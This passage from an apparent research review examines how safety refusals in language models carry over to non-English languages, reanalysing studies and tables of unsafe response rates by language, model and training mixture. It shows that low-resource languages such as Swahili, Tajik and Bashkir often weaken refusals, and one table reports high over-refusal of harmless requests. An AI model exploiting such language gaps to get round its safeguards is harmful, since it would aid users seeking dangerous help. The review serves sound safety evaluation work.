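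Replying in another language could also account for some of the odd values in the 12-by-12 table. The copies trained on Italian and Portuguese answered 79% and 71% of Slovak requests in Slovak, and had the highest unsafe rates for Slovak, 25.3% and 23.7%. The French-trained copy replied in Slovak only 8% of the time and had an unsafe rate of 1.9%. One exception is the Lithuanian-trained copy, which replied in Slovak only 5% of the time but had an unsafe rate of 12.3%.

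Language switching also doesn't explain why English worked better than Lithuanian as a training language for Latvian. The English-trained copy answered 53% of the Latvian requests in Latvian, while the Lithuanian-trained copy did so for only 11%. If switching languages kept the unsafe rate down, the Lithuanian-trained copy should have had the lower rate.

The difference between the two model sizes also complicates the study's main conclusion, that English-only training is not enough. For the 70B model, the average unsafe rate across all twelve languages was 5.1% after English-only training and 0.5% after training on all twelve. Krasnodębska and colleagues write that the twelve-language mixture was best for the 8B model too, but in their figures it had the highest unsafe rate of the four mixtures they tried, at 3.5%, compared with 2.5% for English alone. The twelve-language mixture also contained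 twelve times as many examples as the English-only set, so even the 70B result doesn't separate the effect of adding languages from that of adding examples.

### Other models, same training languages

The result of safety training in one group of languages also depends heavily on the model. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) describes training two models on safety examples in high-resource languages only. After this training, Gemma-2-9B gave unsafe responses to 3.9% of the prompts in MultiJail, a set of harmful requests in several languages, and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B did so for 23.4%. On a second set, AdvBench-x, the rates were 1.2% and 5.9%.

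Distance alone can't explain the difference between Gemma and Qwen. The difference might also come from what each model learned about the languages in pretraining, or from any safety training it had already received. Lemofouet and colleagues report in their review that several studies identify limited pretraining coverage as the main obstacle to safety transfer. One of these studies, from 2024, found that safety training helped mainly in languages well represented in pretraining.

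### Training against bias and toxicity

RefusEU covers too narrow a range of languages to show much about distance from English. Across a wider range, the most direct comparison of distance with data is *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2024), which studies stereotypes and abusive language, not refusals. Its 20 languages include Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese, Korean and Turkish, as well as many European ones.

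The researchers tested seven models and dropped three that too often failed to reply in the language of the prompt. The remaining four were Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, and two models that Cohere trained on 23 languages, Aya 23 and Aya Expanse. The researchers trained all four on English examples only. They did the same with the base versions of two of them, which had not yet been tuned to follow instructions.

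To reduce bias, they trained the models on about 95,000 English sentences, many of them altered to change the gender, race or age of the people mentioned. They measured the effect with CrowS-Pairs, which consists of pairs of nearly identical sentences, one stereotyped and one not. The score is the share of pairs in which the model assigns the stereotyped sentence a higher probability, so 50% is ideal.

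To reduce toxicity, such as insults, threats and profanity, they trained the models using DPO with 25,000 English prompts. They then gave each model the openings of toxic texts in 17 languages, collected 25 continuations of each, and had an automatic classifier score the most toxic one from 0 to 1. They counted only continuations in the language of the prompt, which avoids part of the problem with the 8B model in RefusEU. The average score across the languages other than English fell from 0.54 to 0.32 for Aya 23, from 0.47 to 0.28 for Aya Expanse and from 0.54 to 0.34 for Llama, but only slightly for Gemma, to 0.44.

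Neplenbroek and colleagues then correlated the change in each language with six possible predictors. Three are similarities to English in family, location and syntax, all taken from the URIEL database. The fourth, subword overlap, measures how much the language's tokens overlap with those of English. The fifth, sentence similarity, compares a model's internal activations for the same sentence in English and the other language. The sixth is the language's share of Common Crawl. In the table of correlations, a negative number means that bias or toxicity fell further in languages that were closer to English or had more text in Common Crawl.

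| Test and model | Family | Location | Syntax | Subword overlap | Sentence similarity | Data share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias, Aya 23 | −0.42 | 0.00 | −0.38 | −0.24 | −0.43 | −0.40 |
| Bias, Aya Expanse | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.14 | −0.07 | −0.32 | −0.52 |
| Bias, Gemma 2 9B | −0.28 | −0.45 | −0.33 | −0.64 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Bias, Llama 3.1 8B | −0.11 | 0.31 | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.21 | −0.17 |
| Bias, Gemma 2 9B base | −0.38 | −0.52 | −0.40 | −0.69 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
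| Bias, Llama 3.1 8B base | −0.21 | −0.10 | −0.12 | −0.24 | 0.00 | −0.55 |
| Toxicity, Aya 23 | −0.32 | −0.29 | −0.01 | −0.35 | −0.28 | −0.12 |
| Toxicity, Aya Expanse | −0.30 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.04 |
| Toxicity, Gemma 2 9B | −0.12 | −0.14 | −0.25 | −0.14 | −0.22 | −0.30 |
| Toxicity, Llama 3.1 8B | −0.28 | −0.36 | −0.24 | −0.29 | −0.20 | −0.40 |
| Toxicity, Gemma 2 9B base | −0.31 | −0.46 | −0.57 | −0.59 | −0.67 | −0.60 |
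| Toxicity, Llama 3.1 8B base | −0.19 | 0.15 | −0.09 | 0.14 | 0.08 | −0.44 |

The study set its threshold for significance at p < 0.01. By that standard it reports the following:

- Family, location and syntax had no significant correlation with the change in bias or toxicity in any model.
- For bias, subword overlap and data share were each significant in one model, with a negative sign.
- For toxicity, data share was significant in all four Gemma and Llama models and in neither Aya model.
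- Subword overlap was significant for toxicity in the Gemma base model, and sentence similarity in both Gemma models. In Aya Expanse, sentence similarity had the opposite sign.

For the Aya models, each language's share of Cohere's own Aya Collection reflects the actual training data more closely, but it predicted the changes no better. It was not significantly correlated with the change in bias (−0.19 for Aya 23 and −0.35 for Aya Expanse) or the change in toxicity (−0.10 for Aya 23 and 0.08 for Aya Expanse).

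Neplenbroek and colleagues conclude that the amount of pretraining data best explains the differences between languages. The toxicity figures support this for all four Gemma and Llama models, where data share has a stronger correlation than language family or syntax. The correlations may be weak in the Aya models because Cohere deliberately trained them on many languages, which makes a language's share of web text a poorer guide to its share of their training data.

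However, the reported significance is hard to reconcile with the coefficients. The toxicity test covers 16 languages besides English. With one value per language, a correlation would have to reach about ±0.62 to be significant at that threshold, and only the −0.67 for sentence similarity does. The bias test covers eight languages besides English, so a correlation would have to reach about ±0.83, and none does. The study may have treated several observations per language as independent. It is also odd that the −0.40 for data share is reported as significant when the −0.57 for syntax, in the same set of languages, is not.

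The evidence that data share is a better predictor than distance is weaker if the significance labels are set aside. Across the six models, the toxicity correlations average −0.30 for data share, −0.25 for family and −0.17 for syntax. The correlation with family is negative in all six models, but the correlation with data share is slightly positive in Aya Expanse. For bias, the correlation with data share has the opposite sign in the two Gemma models, where debiasing worked less well in languages with more text. The study also correlates each predictor separately, without controlling for the others.

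Dutch fits neither explanation well. It is one of the closest relatives of English, yet toxicity fell relatively little in it. Neplenbroek and colleagues attribute this to a lack of resources and group Dutch with Maltese and Catalan, but Dutch has far more web text than either.

A 2025 study varied the training language as well, testing 504 combinations of settings across several scripts. Training against toxicity was more effective in Indo-European languages than in others, which the researchers attributed to script and to each language's share of the pretraining data. The result could reflect either relatedness to English or the amount of text available, because the Indo-European languages that researchers usually test tend to have plenty of text.

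### How far toxicity results apply to refusals

Training a model to be less toxic seems to carry over between languages more easily than training it to refuse. Li, Yong and Bach (2024) trained mGPT, a small multilingual model, with DPO on English data alone, and the probability of a toxic continuation fell from 46.8% to 3.9% across 17 languages. They contrast this with earlier work that found only limited transfer for other kinds of safety training. They also found that the similarity between a model's representations of English and of another language predicted how far toxicity fell in that language. Neplenbroek and colleagues could reproduce this last result only in some models.

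One reason for the difference may be that a model can avoid toxic language just by making insults and obscenities less likely in its output, without understanding what the user wants. To refuse, it has to understand the request, because even a request for help with fraud can be polite. Refusal may therefore depend more on both data and grammar than avoiding toxic language does.

RefusEU allows a direct comparison because Krasnodębska and colleagues tested the retrained 8B models on the same toxicity benchmark that Neplenbroek and colleagues used. After English-only training, an average of 1.6% of replies were toxic in the six high-resource languages and 0.4% in the other six. On harmful requests, the unsafe response rate was lower in the high-resource languages, at 1.8% compared with 3.3% in the others. Latvian had the highest unsafe response rate of the twelve languages, at 6.2%, but a toxicity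 rate of 0.2%.

All the toxicity rates are so low that small differences between them mean little, and the low rates in Latvian may partly reflect replies in English. But a language can evidently have a low toxicity rate even when refusals carry over to it badly, with the same model and the same training. The correlations in the Neplenbroek study are therefore only indirect evidence about refusals. The study found no clear effect of syntax, but syntax could still affect refusals, and the moderate correlations with data share don't show how much data matters for refusals.

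## Tests of released models across many languages

Experiments such as RefusEU control the language of the safety examples, but they cover few models and mostly European languages. Tests of released models cover many more models and languages, but give only indirect evidence of transfer. They can still show whether a language's distance from English helps predict where a given model's refusals will be weak.

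### A regression with a distance term

Da Silva and Westphall (2026), in *Além da Distância Linguística* ("Beyond Linguistic Distance"), included typological distance as a predictor in a regression on unsafe responses. They chose eight assistants that developers had adapted to a particular language, two each for Portuguese, Italian, Swedish and Bulgarian. Before the analysis, they labelled one model in each pair weak and the other strong, based on how recent it was and how much safety training its documentation described. These labels are rough because the models in a pair also differ in size, base model and training data.

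The harmful requests came from StrongREJECT, a test that gives no credit to replies that agree to help but contain nothing useful. NLLB-200, a translation program, put 313 requests into Arabic, Bulgarian, Danish, Finnish, Italian, Norwegian, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish, Swahili, Swedish and Ukrainian. The researchers dropped 48 bad translations, 20 of them Finnish and 10 Ukrainian, which left 4,021 requests per model, including the English ones. The same program translated the replies back into English, and a language model scored each one from 0 to 1 for usable harmful content. Any score above 0, a low threshold, counted as a harmful answer.

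The hypothesis was that models give more harmful answers in languages further from the one they were adapted to. For request *k*, model *M* and test language *L*, with π as the probability of a harmful answer, the regression is:

- log(π / (1 − π)) = α + δ(*M*) + β₁ × distance(*M*, *L*) + β₂ × competence(*M*, *L*) + *u*(*k*) + *u*(*L*)

The left side is the log odds again. The terms on the right are:

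- α + δ(*M*) gives each model its own baseline, so a generally unsafe model does not distort the slope.
- Distance is the URIEL+ angular distance between the adapted language and the test language, in standard deviations from the mean.
- Competence comes from Belebele, a multiple-choice reading test with the same questions in many languages. It averages two standardised scores: the share of questions the model gets right in the test language, and the share on which it gives the same answer as in its adapted language.
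- *u*(*k*) and *u*(*L*) allow some requests and some languages to produce more harmful answers than others for every model. The regression treats them as random draws around zero, which is why statisticians call it a mixed-effects model.

If the hypothesis were right, β₁ would be positive. The estimate was −0.117, which is an odds ratio of 0.89 (95% interval 0.85 to 0.93), so the odds of a harmful answer were slightly lower in more distant languages. An unsafe response rate of 20% would fall to about 18% in a language one standard deviation further from English. Going by the published distances, one standard deviation is about 0.14 on the URIEL+ scale.

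The interval is probably too narrow, because the regression's 31,778 replies come from only 104 combinations of model and language, and it has no term for effects specific to each combination. The estimate also depends on which models are included. Fitting the regression separately to the weak and the strong models gives an odds ratio of 0.76 for each, so the pooled estimate lies outside the range of the two separate ones. The competence coefficient also changes a lot between the fits.

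Da Silva and Westphall had also required in advance that the slope have the same sign in the weak and the strong model of each pair. Only the Swedish pair met this condition, but both of its slopes were negative, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicted. The table gives each model's unsafe response rates and the rank correlation between those rates and distance.

| Model | Adapted to | Label | Rate in that language | Rate in the other 12 | Correlation with distance |
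|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sagui-7B | Portuguese | Weak | 92.0% | 60.4% | −0.53 |
| Sabiá-3 | Portuguese | Strong | 5.4% | 8.2% | 0.52 |
| LLaMAntino-2 | Italian | Weak | 67.1% | 49.6% | −0.72 |
| LLaMAntino-3-ANITA | Italian | Strong | 8.3% | 10.6% | 0.16 |
| GPT-SW3 | Swedish | Weak | 59.4% | 24.0% | −0.68 |
| AI Sweden Llama-3 | Swedish | Strong | 72.6% | 33.4% | −0.56 |
| BgGPT-7B | Bulgarian | Weak | 90.4% | 73.3% | −0.36 |
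| BgGPT-Gemma-2-9B | Bulgarian | Strong | 9.0% | 10.8% | 0.42 |

### Why unsafe models look safer in distant languages

The sign of the correlation varies with how safe the model is in its own language. All five models that gave harmful answers to more than half of the requests in their own language have negative correlations, including AI Sweden's, despite its label. The three that did so for less than 10% have positive correlations.

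Part of the reason is that a model already answering 90% of harmful requests in Bulgarian can hardly do worse in other languages. The regression also seems to include the adapted languages at distance 0, because it has too many replies to have left them out. The five unsafe models had some of their highest rates at that distance, which lowers the slope.

Comprehension probably matters more. GPT-SW3 gave harmful answers to 73% of requests in English, 59% in Swedish and 52% in Norwegian, but only 2% to 5% in Ukrainian, Swahili, Arabic, Finnish, Russian and Bulgarian. Its tokeniser splits the Arabic, Bulgarian, Russian and Ukrainian requests into more than three times as many pieces as the Swedish ones, a sign that it was not built for those languages. A model that can barely understand a request or write a sentence in reply can't give a useful harmful answer. A one-standard-deviation rise in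 reading competence went with about three times the odds of a harmful answer, which fits this explanation. Da Silva and Westphall caution that this doesn't prove competence makes models unsafe.

The recorded refusals seem to contradict this, but the grader probably labelled many useless replies as refusals. Outside Swedish, GPT-SW3's recorded refusal rate was 75% and its unsafe response rate 24%, which leaves almost no room for confused replies. Yet the model answered 73% of harmful requests in English, so it is hard to believe that it recognised and declined nearly all of them in Ukrainian.

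The two groups of models differ most clearly in Swahili. It had the lowest unsafe response rate of the 13 languages in four of the five unsafe models, and the highest in all three safe ones. A model apparently needs some ability in Swahili before weak refusals in that language can do any harm.

The study also measures distance from the language each model was adapted to, but a model's refusals may not come from training in that language. LLaMAntino-3-ANITA, an Italian adaptation of Llama 3, gave harmful answers to 1% of requests in English and 8% in Italian. Sabiá-3 did so for 1% in English and 5% in Portuguese. These rates suggest that the refusals came largely from English safety training, in which case distance from Italian or Portuguese is the wrong measure. The negative result is therefore evidence against an effect of distance from the adapted language, but much weaker evidence about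 distance from English.

Although da Silva and Westphall's regression includes distance, it also omits the amount of text, for which reading competence is only a partial proxy. Kanepajs and colleagues included the amount of text but not distance.

### How much depends on Swahili

Da Silva and Westphall also ran Llama 3.1 8B as an English-aligned reference. They left it out of the regression, but its results are the closest the study comes to testing distance from English. In English, 3% of its responses were unsafe.

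| Test language | Distance from English | Unsafe response rate |
|---|---|---|
| Danish | 0.37 | 13% |
| Portuguese | 0.41 | 10% |
| Norwegian | 0.44 | 7% |
| Swedish | 0.45 | 7% |
| Bulgarian | 0.46 | 20% |
| Ukrainian | 0.46 | 5% |
| Finnish | 0.47 | 25% |
| Spanish | 0.47 | 6% |
| Italian | 0.48 | 6% |
| Arabic | 0.49 | 10% |
| Russian | 0.50 | 8% |
| Swahili | 0.55 | 39% |

The correlation between the two columns is calculated from three sums, which use each language's differences from the average distance (0.4625) and the average rate (13%). Multiplying each language's two differences together and adding the twelve products gives 2.29. The squared differences add up to 0.0222 for distance and 1,146 for the rates.

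- Correlation over all 12 languages: 2.29 / √(0.0222 × 1,146) = 0.45

Swahili's product alone is 0.0875 × 26, or 2.275, which is 99% of the total. The other eleven almost cancel out. Leaving Swahili out and recalculating the averages gives:

- Correlation over 11 languages: −0.19 / √(0.0139 × 408.5) = −0.08

Even the first figure could easily be due to chance, since with 12 languages a correlation has to reach about 0.58 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The rank correlation, which is less affected by extreme values, is 0.13 with Swahili included.

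For all three safe adapted models, the correlation between their rates and distance from English is positive with Swahili included and negative without it. With Swahili, it is 0.58 for Sabiá-3, 0.55 for LLaMAntino-3-ANITA and 0.25 for BgGPT-Gemma. Without Swahili, it is −0.08, −0.13 and −0.21 respectively. Sabiá-3 gives the distance hypothesis some support if distance is measured from Portuguese, as the study intended. Its correlation is then 0.33 with Swahili and 0.45 without, which is too weak to be significant with eleven languages.

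Dropping Swahili doesn't show that distance is irrelevant, because its 39% rate is a real and serious failure of refusals. But Swahili is both the most distant of the twelve languages and by far the poorest in web text, so either could explain its high rate. Among the other eleven, rates differ widely between languages at the same distance from English. Bulgarian and Ukrainian, both at 0.46, had rates of 20% and 5%, and Finnish and Spanish, both at 0.47, had rates of 25% and 6%. Danish, the closest of all, had a higher rate than Arabic or Russian. Translation may explain some of this, because Finnish had the most flagged translations (58 of the 148), and the final check on those relied on a language model that nobody had calibrated against human judgment.

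*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports a much smaller test of the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, also with NLLB-200 translations. Out of 75 requests in each language, the model gave unsafe answers to none in English, 5 in Tagalog, and 8 each in Swahili and Bengali. Bengali is related to English and Tagalog is not, but a difference of three answers is too small to support a conclusion. The rate of unsafe answers in Swahili was 11% in this test and 39% in the Brazilian study. The two studies used different requests and graders, so their rates can't be combined to estimate an effect of distance.

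### Language families among 78 low-resource languages

A sample with one African language can't separate the effects of Swahili's distance from English and its lack of text. Welo Data's *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* describes a test with many more. The company translated harmful prompts, along with some controversial and safe ones, from English into 78 low-resource languages, using commercial translation systems and human checks of a sample. It ran the prompts on ten models, and an automatic grader marked each of the more than 210,000 replies safe or unsafe.

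Between English and the low-resource languages, unsafe response rates rose by 20 to 25 percentage points for some models and by 6 to 9 points for others. A few models changed little because they were unsafe in every language. The increase could be larger for a single type of harm. MultiLingual's *New Welo Data Research Finds LLM Safety Does Not Reliably Transfer*, which carries the company's announcement, reports that unsafe answers to hateful requests rose from below 10% in English to between 40% and 50% in several languages.

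Language family was a strong predictor of unsafe answers. The odds of an unsafe answer were 60% to 90% higher in Niger-Congo and Nilo-Saharan languages than in low-resource Indo-European ones. If the Indo-European rate were 20%, for example, the rate in the other two families would be about 29% to 32%. Word order, coded by standard classes such as subject-verb-object, had no meaningful effect.

Welo Data reports relatively small gaps for Indo-European languages, the family that includes English, and also for Austronesian languages, which include Tagalog, Javanese and Malagasy. Austronesian is no closer to English on the family tree than Niger-Congo is, so it is doubtful that the family result supports the distance explanation. Something other than shared ancestry with English must explain why the results for Austronesian and Niger-Congo languages differ.

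The result on word order agrees with this. The Niger-Congo family was one of the two worst, although Yoruba, Swahili and many of its other languages share the basic word order of English. If that order helped refusals carry over, the family should have done comparatively well. The finding covers only the order of subject, object and verb, and the company says other grammatical traits shared within a family could play an indirect part.

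Welo Data attributes the differences between families to the availability of data and how well models represent each language. Its summary doesn't indicate that anyone tested this by including data volume in the regression. Limiting the sample to low-resource languages removes the largest contrasts, but those languages still vary widely in how much text they have. A family whose languages have a hundredth as much text as another's could look riskier for that reason alone.

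The study is also hard to evaluate because its published summary doesn't name the ten models or give confidence intervals for the odds, rates for individual languages, or the number of languages in each family. The number per family matters because languages in the same family are not independent observations. If the study included only three or four Nilo-Saharan languages, the result for that family could reflect those languages rather than the family as a whole.

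Welo Data also has a commercial interest in the conclusion. It sells training data and multilingual evaluations, and on its results page it invites developers to have their own models tested. That is no reason to reject the findings, and a company trying to alarm its customers would have had little reason to report that word order made no difference. But its later public leaderboard is not good evidence of how large the gap typically is, because the company picked the 50 prompts to maximise the difference between English and low-resource languages, and chose the 35 low-resource languages partly for their large gaps. This selection made it very likely that the models would look less safe outside English.

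### An item response model

In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, refusals worked better in some other language than in English for more than a third of the model configurations. Everything so far has assumed that they work best in English.

Zhang and colleagues tested 16 commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek on MultiJail, which has 315 harmful requests in each of ten languages: English, Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean, Thai, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. They ran most models at four randomness settings, for a total of 61 configurations, and repeated every request ten times in each. GPT-5.2 graded the 1.9 million replies.

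A raw unsafe response rate mixes the safety of the model with the difficulty of the requests. Zhang and colleagues separated the two with item response theory, the method they borrowed from educational testing. In their version, the probability that model *j* gives a safe reply to request *i* in language *L* is:

- P(safe) = σ( αᵢ × [ (θⱼ + δⱼₗ) − (βᵢ + γₗ + τᵢₗ) ] ), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ˣ)

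The function σ turns any number into a probability. It gives 50% at zero, more when the model's safety exceeds the difficulty of the request, and less when it falls short. The terms build up as follows:

1. θⱼ is the general safety of the model, and βᵢ is how hard the request is to handle safely in English. In English, these two and αᵢ are all that matters.
2. αᵢ is how sharply the request separates safe models from unsafe ones. A high value makes the probability change quickly as the gap between safety and difficulty changes.
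3. γₗ is the extra difficulty that a language adds to every request, for every model.
4. δⱼₗ is the adjustment to one model's safety in one language. A positive value means that the model is safer there than its English record and the general difficulty of the language would suggest.
5. τᵢₗ is the extra difficulty of one request in one language, such as a crime that loses its name in translation.

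With invented values of θ = 1.5, β = 0 and α = 2, the chance of a safe reply in English is σ(3), or 95%. If Swahili adds a general difficulty of 0.3 and this model is 0.4 less safe in Swahili, the chance falls to σ(1.6), or 83%. If the request is also unusually hard in Swahili, with τ = 1, the chance falls to σ(−0.4), or 40%.

The data alone can't separate γ from τ, because adding 0.5 to a language's general difficulty (γ) and subtracting 0.5 from all its request-specific terms (τ) would leave every prediction unchanged. Zhang and colleagues therefore picked the 40 requests that behaved most alike across languages and held their τ close to zero, which anchors the scale. They also used a statistical assumption that shrinks most other τ values towards zero unless the replies give clear evidence for a larger value.

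An effect of distance from English could appear in any of the three language terms. If distance weakened refusals in every model, γ should rise with distance. If the effect depended on how a model was trained, it would appear in δ.

The request-specific term τ is weak evidence that the amount of data in a language matters. In Javanese, 44% of the non-anchor requests had an extra difficulty larger than the general shift for the language, and in Swahili 34% did, compared with 17% to 27% in the other seven languages. Javanese and Swahili both have little text. Language family would not single them out, because five of the other seven (Chinese, Korean, Thai, Vietnamese and Arabic) are also unrelated to English, and only Italian and Bengali are related to it. Script and word order would not either, because Javanese and Swahili are normally written in the Latin alphabet and put the verb between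 subject and object, as English does.

### When English is the least safe language

English had the highest unsafe response rate of the ten languages in 22 of the 61 configurations: all 16 for xAI's Grok, all 4 for DeepSeek's models and 2 of the 5 for Anthropic's Claude. OpenAI's GPT models more often had their highest rate in Swahili or Javanese, as one would expect from earlier research.

The gap was largest in Grok. Its unsafe response rate, averaged over its 16 configurations, was 22.0% in English, 15.4% in Javanese, 14.7% in Swahili and 12.3% in Bengali. In the versions that answer without reasoning first, the rate was 35.4% in English and 18.8% in Bengali.

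Zhang and colleagues checked in several ways whether this could be an artefact. When they refitted the statistical model with each of the other nine languages as the reference, they found between 19 and 22 such configurations. Configurations of the same model are not independent, so they also kept just one for each of the 16 models, and English was least safe in 6. If all ten languages were equally likely to be least safe, the expected number would be between 1 and 2. They also read 300 pairs of replies from the affected configurations and found detailed help in English alongside short refusals in the low-resource language.

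The result on a second set of requests, XSafety, is more ambiguous. English was again the least safe language in 22 configurations, this time out of 53, but eight Grok configurations had dropped out of that group and eight GPT configurations had replaced them. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the finding is not confined to Grok or to one set of requests. It also means that whether English comes last for a given model depends on the requests used to test it.

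Nobody has a good explanation for why the models differ. Grok's non-reasoning versions resemble the unsafe models in the Brazilian study, in that their refusals are already weak in English and have less room to weaken in other languages. That explanation doesn't fit DeepSeek, whose unsafe response rate was only about 3% overall. Zhang and colleagues suggest that companies may aim for different balances between helpfulness and safety. The MultiJail requests were also originally written in English, so they may work best in English, but that would apply to every model and can't explain why the GPT models show the opposite pattern.

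*AIR-BENCH Live*, which used different requests and a different grader, gives some support for the DeepSeek result. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 0.49 for safety in English and 0.52 across four languages, including English. DeepSeek R1 scored 0.45 and 0.48. Most of the other models without a perfect score scored the same or slightly higher in English.

Open-weight models differ from one another in the same way. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) tested eight of them in up to 60 languages. They took 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard set, and replaced the words that made each one harmful with a slot. They then translated the template and filled the slot in the new language. The table covers seven of the models.

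| Model | Unsafe rate, original English | Unsafe rate, translated | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 7.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.5% | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 3.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 31.8% |
| Apertus-8B | 8.5% | 10.1% | 10.2% |
| Apertus-70B | 8.5% | 13.0% | 5.3% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 4.6% |

Llama was less safe in English than in translation, while Olmo gave no harmful answers in English and many in other languages. Because the slots were refilled, the translated requests don't exactly match the English ones, so part of each gap may come from the change in content. That can't explain why the gaps for Llama and Olmo go in opposite directions, because both models received the same requests. The direction of Gemma's gap depended on the set of requests, as it did for some of the commercial models. On a second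 set, Gemma was safer in English, at 0.8% against 3.2% in translation.

### What this means for distance as a predictor

The distance between English and Swahili is the same for every model, so it can't explain why Swahili is riskier than English for one model and safer for another. In a regression over many models, a single distance coefficient would average positive slopes with negative ones. That coefficient could be close to zero even if distance mattered a great deal in some models, and its sign would depend on which models the researchers included. Across all 61 configurations combined, English was the least safe of the ten languages, mainly because of Grok. Someone analyzing those combined rates might conclude that distance from English makes models safer.

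Fitting a separate slope for distance in each model would solve this problem. Distance might then predict refusals well in models whose safety training was mostly in English, and poorly in the rest. Da Silva and Westphall's eight models show a similar split between safe and unsafe ones, but their regression fitted a single slope to all eight.

A weaker form of the distance explanation, covering only the order of the other languages, could still hold for models that do worst in English. Grok was safer in Bengali than in Swahili or Javanese, and Bengali is the only one of the three related to English. But Bengali also has more web text than the other two, so the data explanation fits this order equally well.

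Zhang and colleagues also tested how well different facts predict whether a reply will be safe. The results put a rough limit on how much distance could contribute. The researchers held out a fifth of the replies and used the rest to predict whether each held-out reply was safe. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen safe reply is rated more likely to be safe than a randomly chosen unsafe one, so guessing scores 0.5.

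| Prediction based on | Score |
|---|---|
| Average rate for the language | 0.529 |
| Average rate for the model | 0.701 |
| Average rate for the model in that language | 0.711 |
| Average rate for the request in that language | 0.894 |
| Full item response model | 0.939 |

Predictions from the language alone were barely better than guessing. Distance gives each language a single number, so a prediction from distance alone could hardly beat one from the language's average. Opposite patterns in different models cancel out in the first row but not in the third, where each model can have its own pattern across languages. Even there, adding the language to the model's identity as a predictor raised the score by only 0.01. Which model was tested and how the request was worded mattered much more.

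These scores cover only ten languages and models that mostly refuse, and they can hide gaps that matter in practice, such as the one between Grok's 35.4% and 18.8%. The effect of language could be larger in the rarest of Welo Data's 78 languages, which have less text available than any of these ten.

The average gap may also be shrinking. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) repeated the MultiJail test on 13 models released in 2025 and 2026. The unsafe response rate was 24.5% in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, and 22.2% in English, Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese. For the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the rates for the two groups were within one point of each other. The study reports a p-value of 0.24 for the overall difference, which is hard to reconcile with its 81,900 replies, but 2.3 points is a small gap whether or not it is statistically significant. Language also had limited effect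 in *Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026), which tested three models as agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, in seven languages including Urdu and Telugu.

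## Related and unrelated languages with similar amounts of data

Comparing two well-chosen languages can reveal effects that are hidden when dozens are pooled. Czech and Slovak were such a pair, because they are equally far from English but have different amounts of text. In most of the pairs below, the two languages have similar amounts of text, but one is closer to English. If distance matters, refusals should be stronger in the closer one. The amounts of text are only roughly matched, because most of the studies don't report how much text their models were trained on, and one language can have several times more web text than another in the same resource class.

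### Tajik, Bashkir and Belarusian

Tajik and Bashkir are nearly a matched pair. Tajik, an Iranian language, is distantly related to English, while Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia, has no known relation to it. Both are in resource class 1, use the Cyrillic alphabet and put the verb last. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) gave Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct the same harmful requests in these two languages and three others. WildGuard, an open-source moderation model, classified each reply as a refusal or not.

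| Language | Family | Class | Script | Not refused | Separation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Indo-European (Germanic) | 5 | Latin | 4.9% | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | Indo-European (Slavic) | 3 | Cyrillic | 24.7% | 0.169 |
| Yoruba | Niger-Congo | 2 | Latin | 61.5% | 0.085 |
| Bashkir | Turkic | 1 | Cyrillic | 87.9% | 0.046 |
| Tajik | Indo-European (Iranian) | 1 | Cyrillic | 92.0% | 0.065 |

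Tajik showed no visible benefit from being related to English, and had the highest rate of all. The paper doesn't give the number of requests, but its confidence intervals imply more than 500 per language, so the four-point gap between Tajik and Bashkir is slightly larger than chance would usually produce. Both rates are close to the maximum, though, which leaves little room for a difference in either direction. The comparison with Yoruba is more informative. Yoruba is unrelated to English but one data class higher than Tajik, and the model refused 38.5% of requests in Yoruba, compared with 8.0% in Tajik.

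The fifth column, labelled compliance in the paper, covers every reply that WildGuard did not count as a refusal, including nonsense. In Belarusian, 24.7% of replies were not refusals, but only about 16% were successful attacks by the paper's measure. The unsafe response rates in Tajik and Bashkir may therefore be well below 90%. Translation is another weakness. Ivanova used Google's translation service, checked the results using knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi, and was least confident about Bashkir. Garbled requests in Bashkir may have made refusals look weaker than they are.

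The strength of refusals across the five languages matches their resource class perfectly. It also matches dominant word order, because English, Belarusian and Yoruba put the verb between subject and object, while the two languages with the weakest refusals put it last. The study is therefore good evidence that data matters more than family, but it can't separate the effect of data from that of word order. The only large difference that word order doesn't explain is the one between Belarusian and Yoruba, which family and data both predict.

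The separation score, or silhouette score, measures how cleanly the model's internal activations separate harmful requests from harmless ones. For each request, *a* is the average distance to the other requests in its own group, and *b* is the average distance to the requests in the other group.

- Separation score: (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*), averaged over all requests

A score of 1 means the two groups are tight and far apart, and a score near 0 means they overlap. Tajik scored slightly higher than Bashkir, as family distance predicts, even though the model refused less in Tajik. The 95% intervals for the two languages just touch at 0.061, and the difference between their scores is far smaller than the gap between either language and Belarusian.

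Belarusian probably benefits from its similarity to Russian, which has far more text. The two share an alphabet, much of their grammar and enough words for a Russian speaker to check the translations. Tajik also has a large relative, Iranian Persian, which its speakers can largely understand. But Persian is written in Arabic script and Tajik in Cyrillic, so the two share almost no tokens. Belarusian may have done so much better than Tajik because a relative's text helps mainly when the script matches. Belarusian's higher class could also explain the gap, and five languages are too few to tell which matters more.

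Thai is in class 3, like Belarusian, but is unrelated to English. The 2025 study that Ivanova extends still counted it among the languages with reliable refusals, a standard that Belarusian does not meet. The comparison is rough because the classes are broad, and Thai very likely has more web text than Belarusian.

### Nigerian Pidgin and Yoruba

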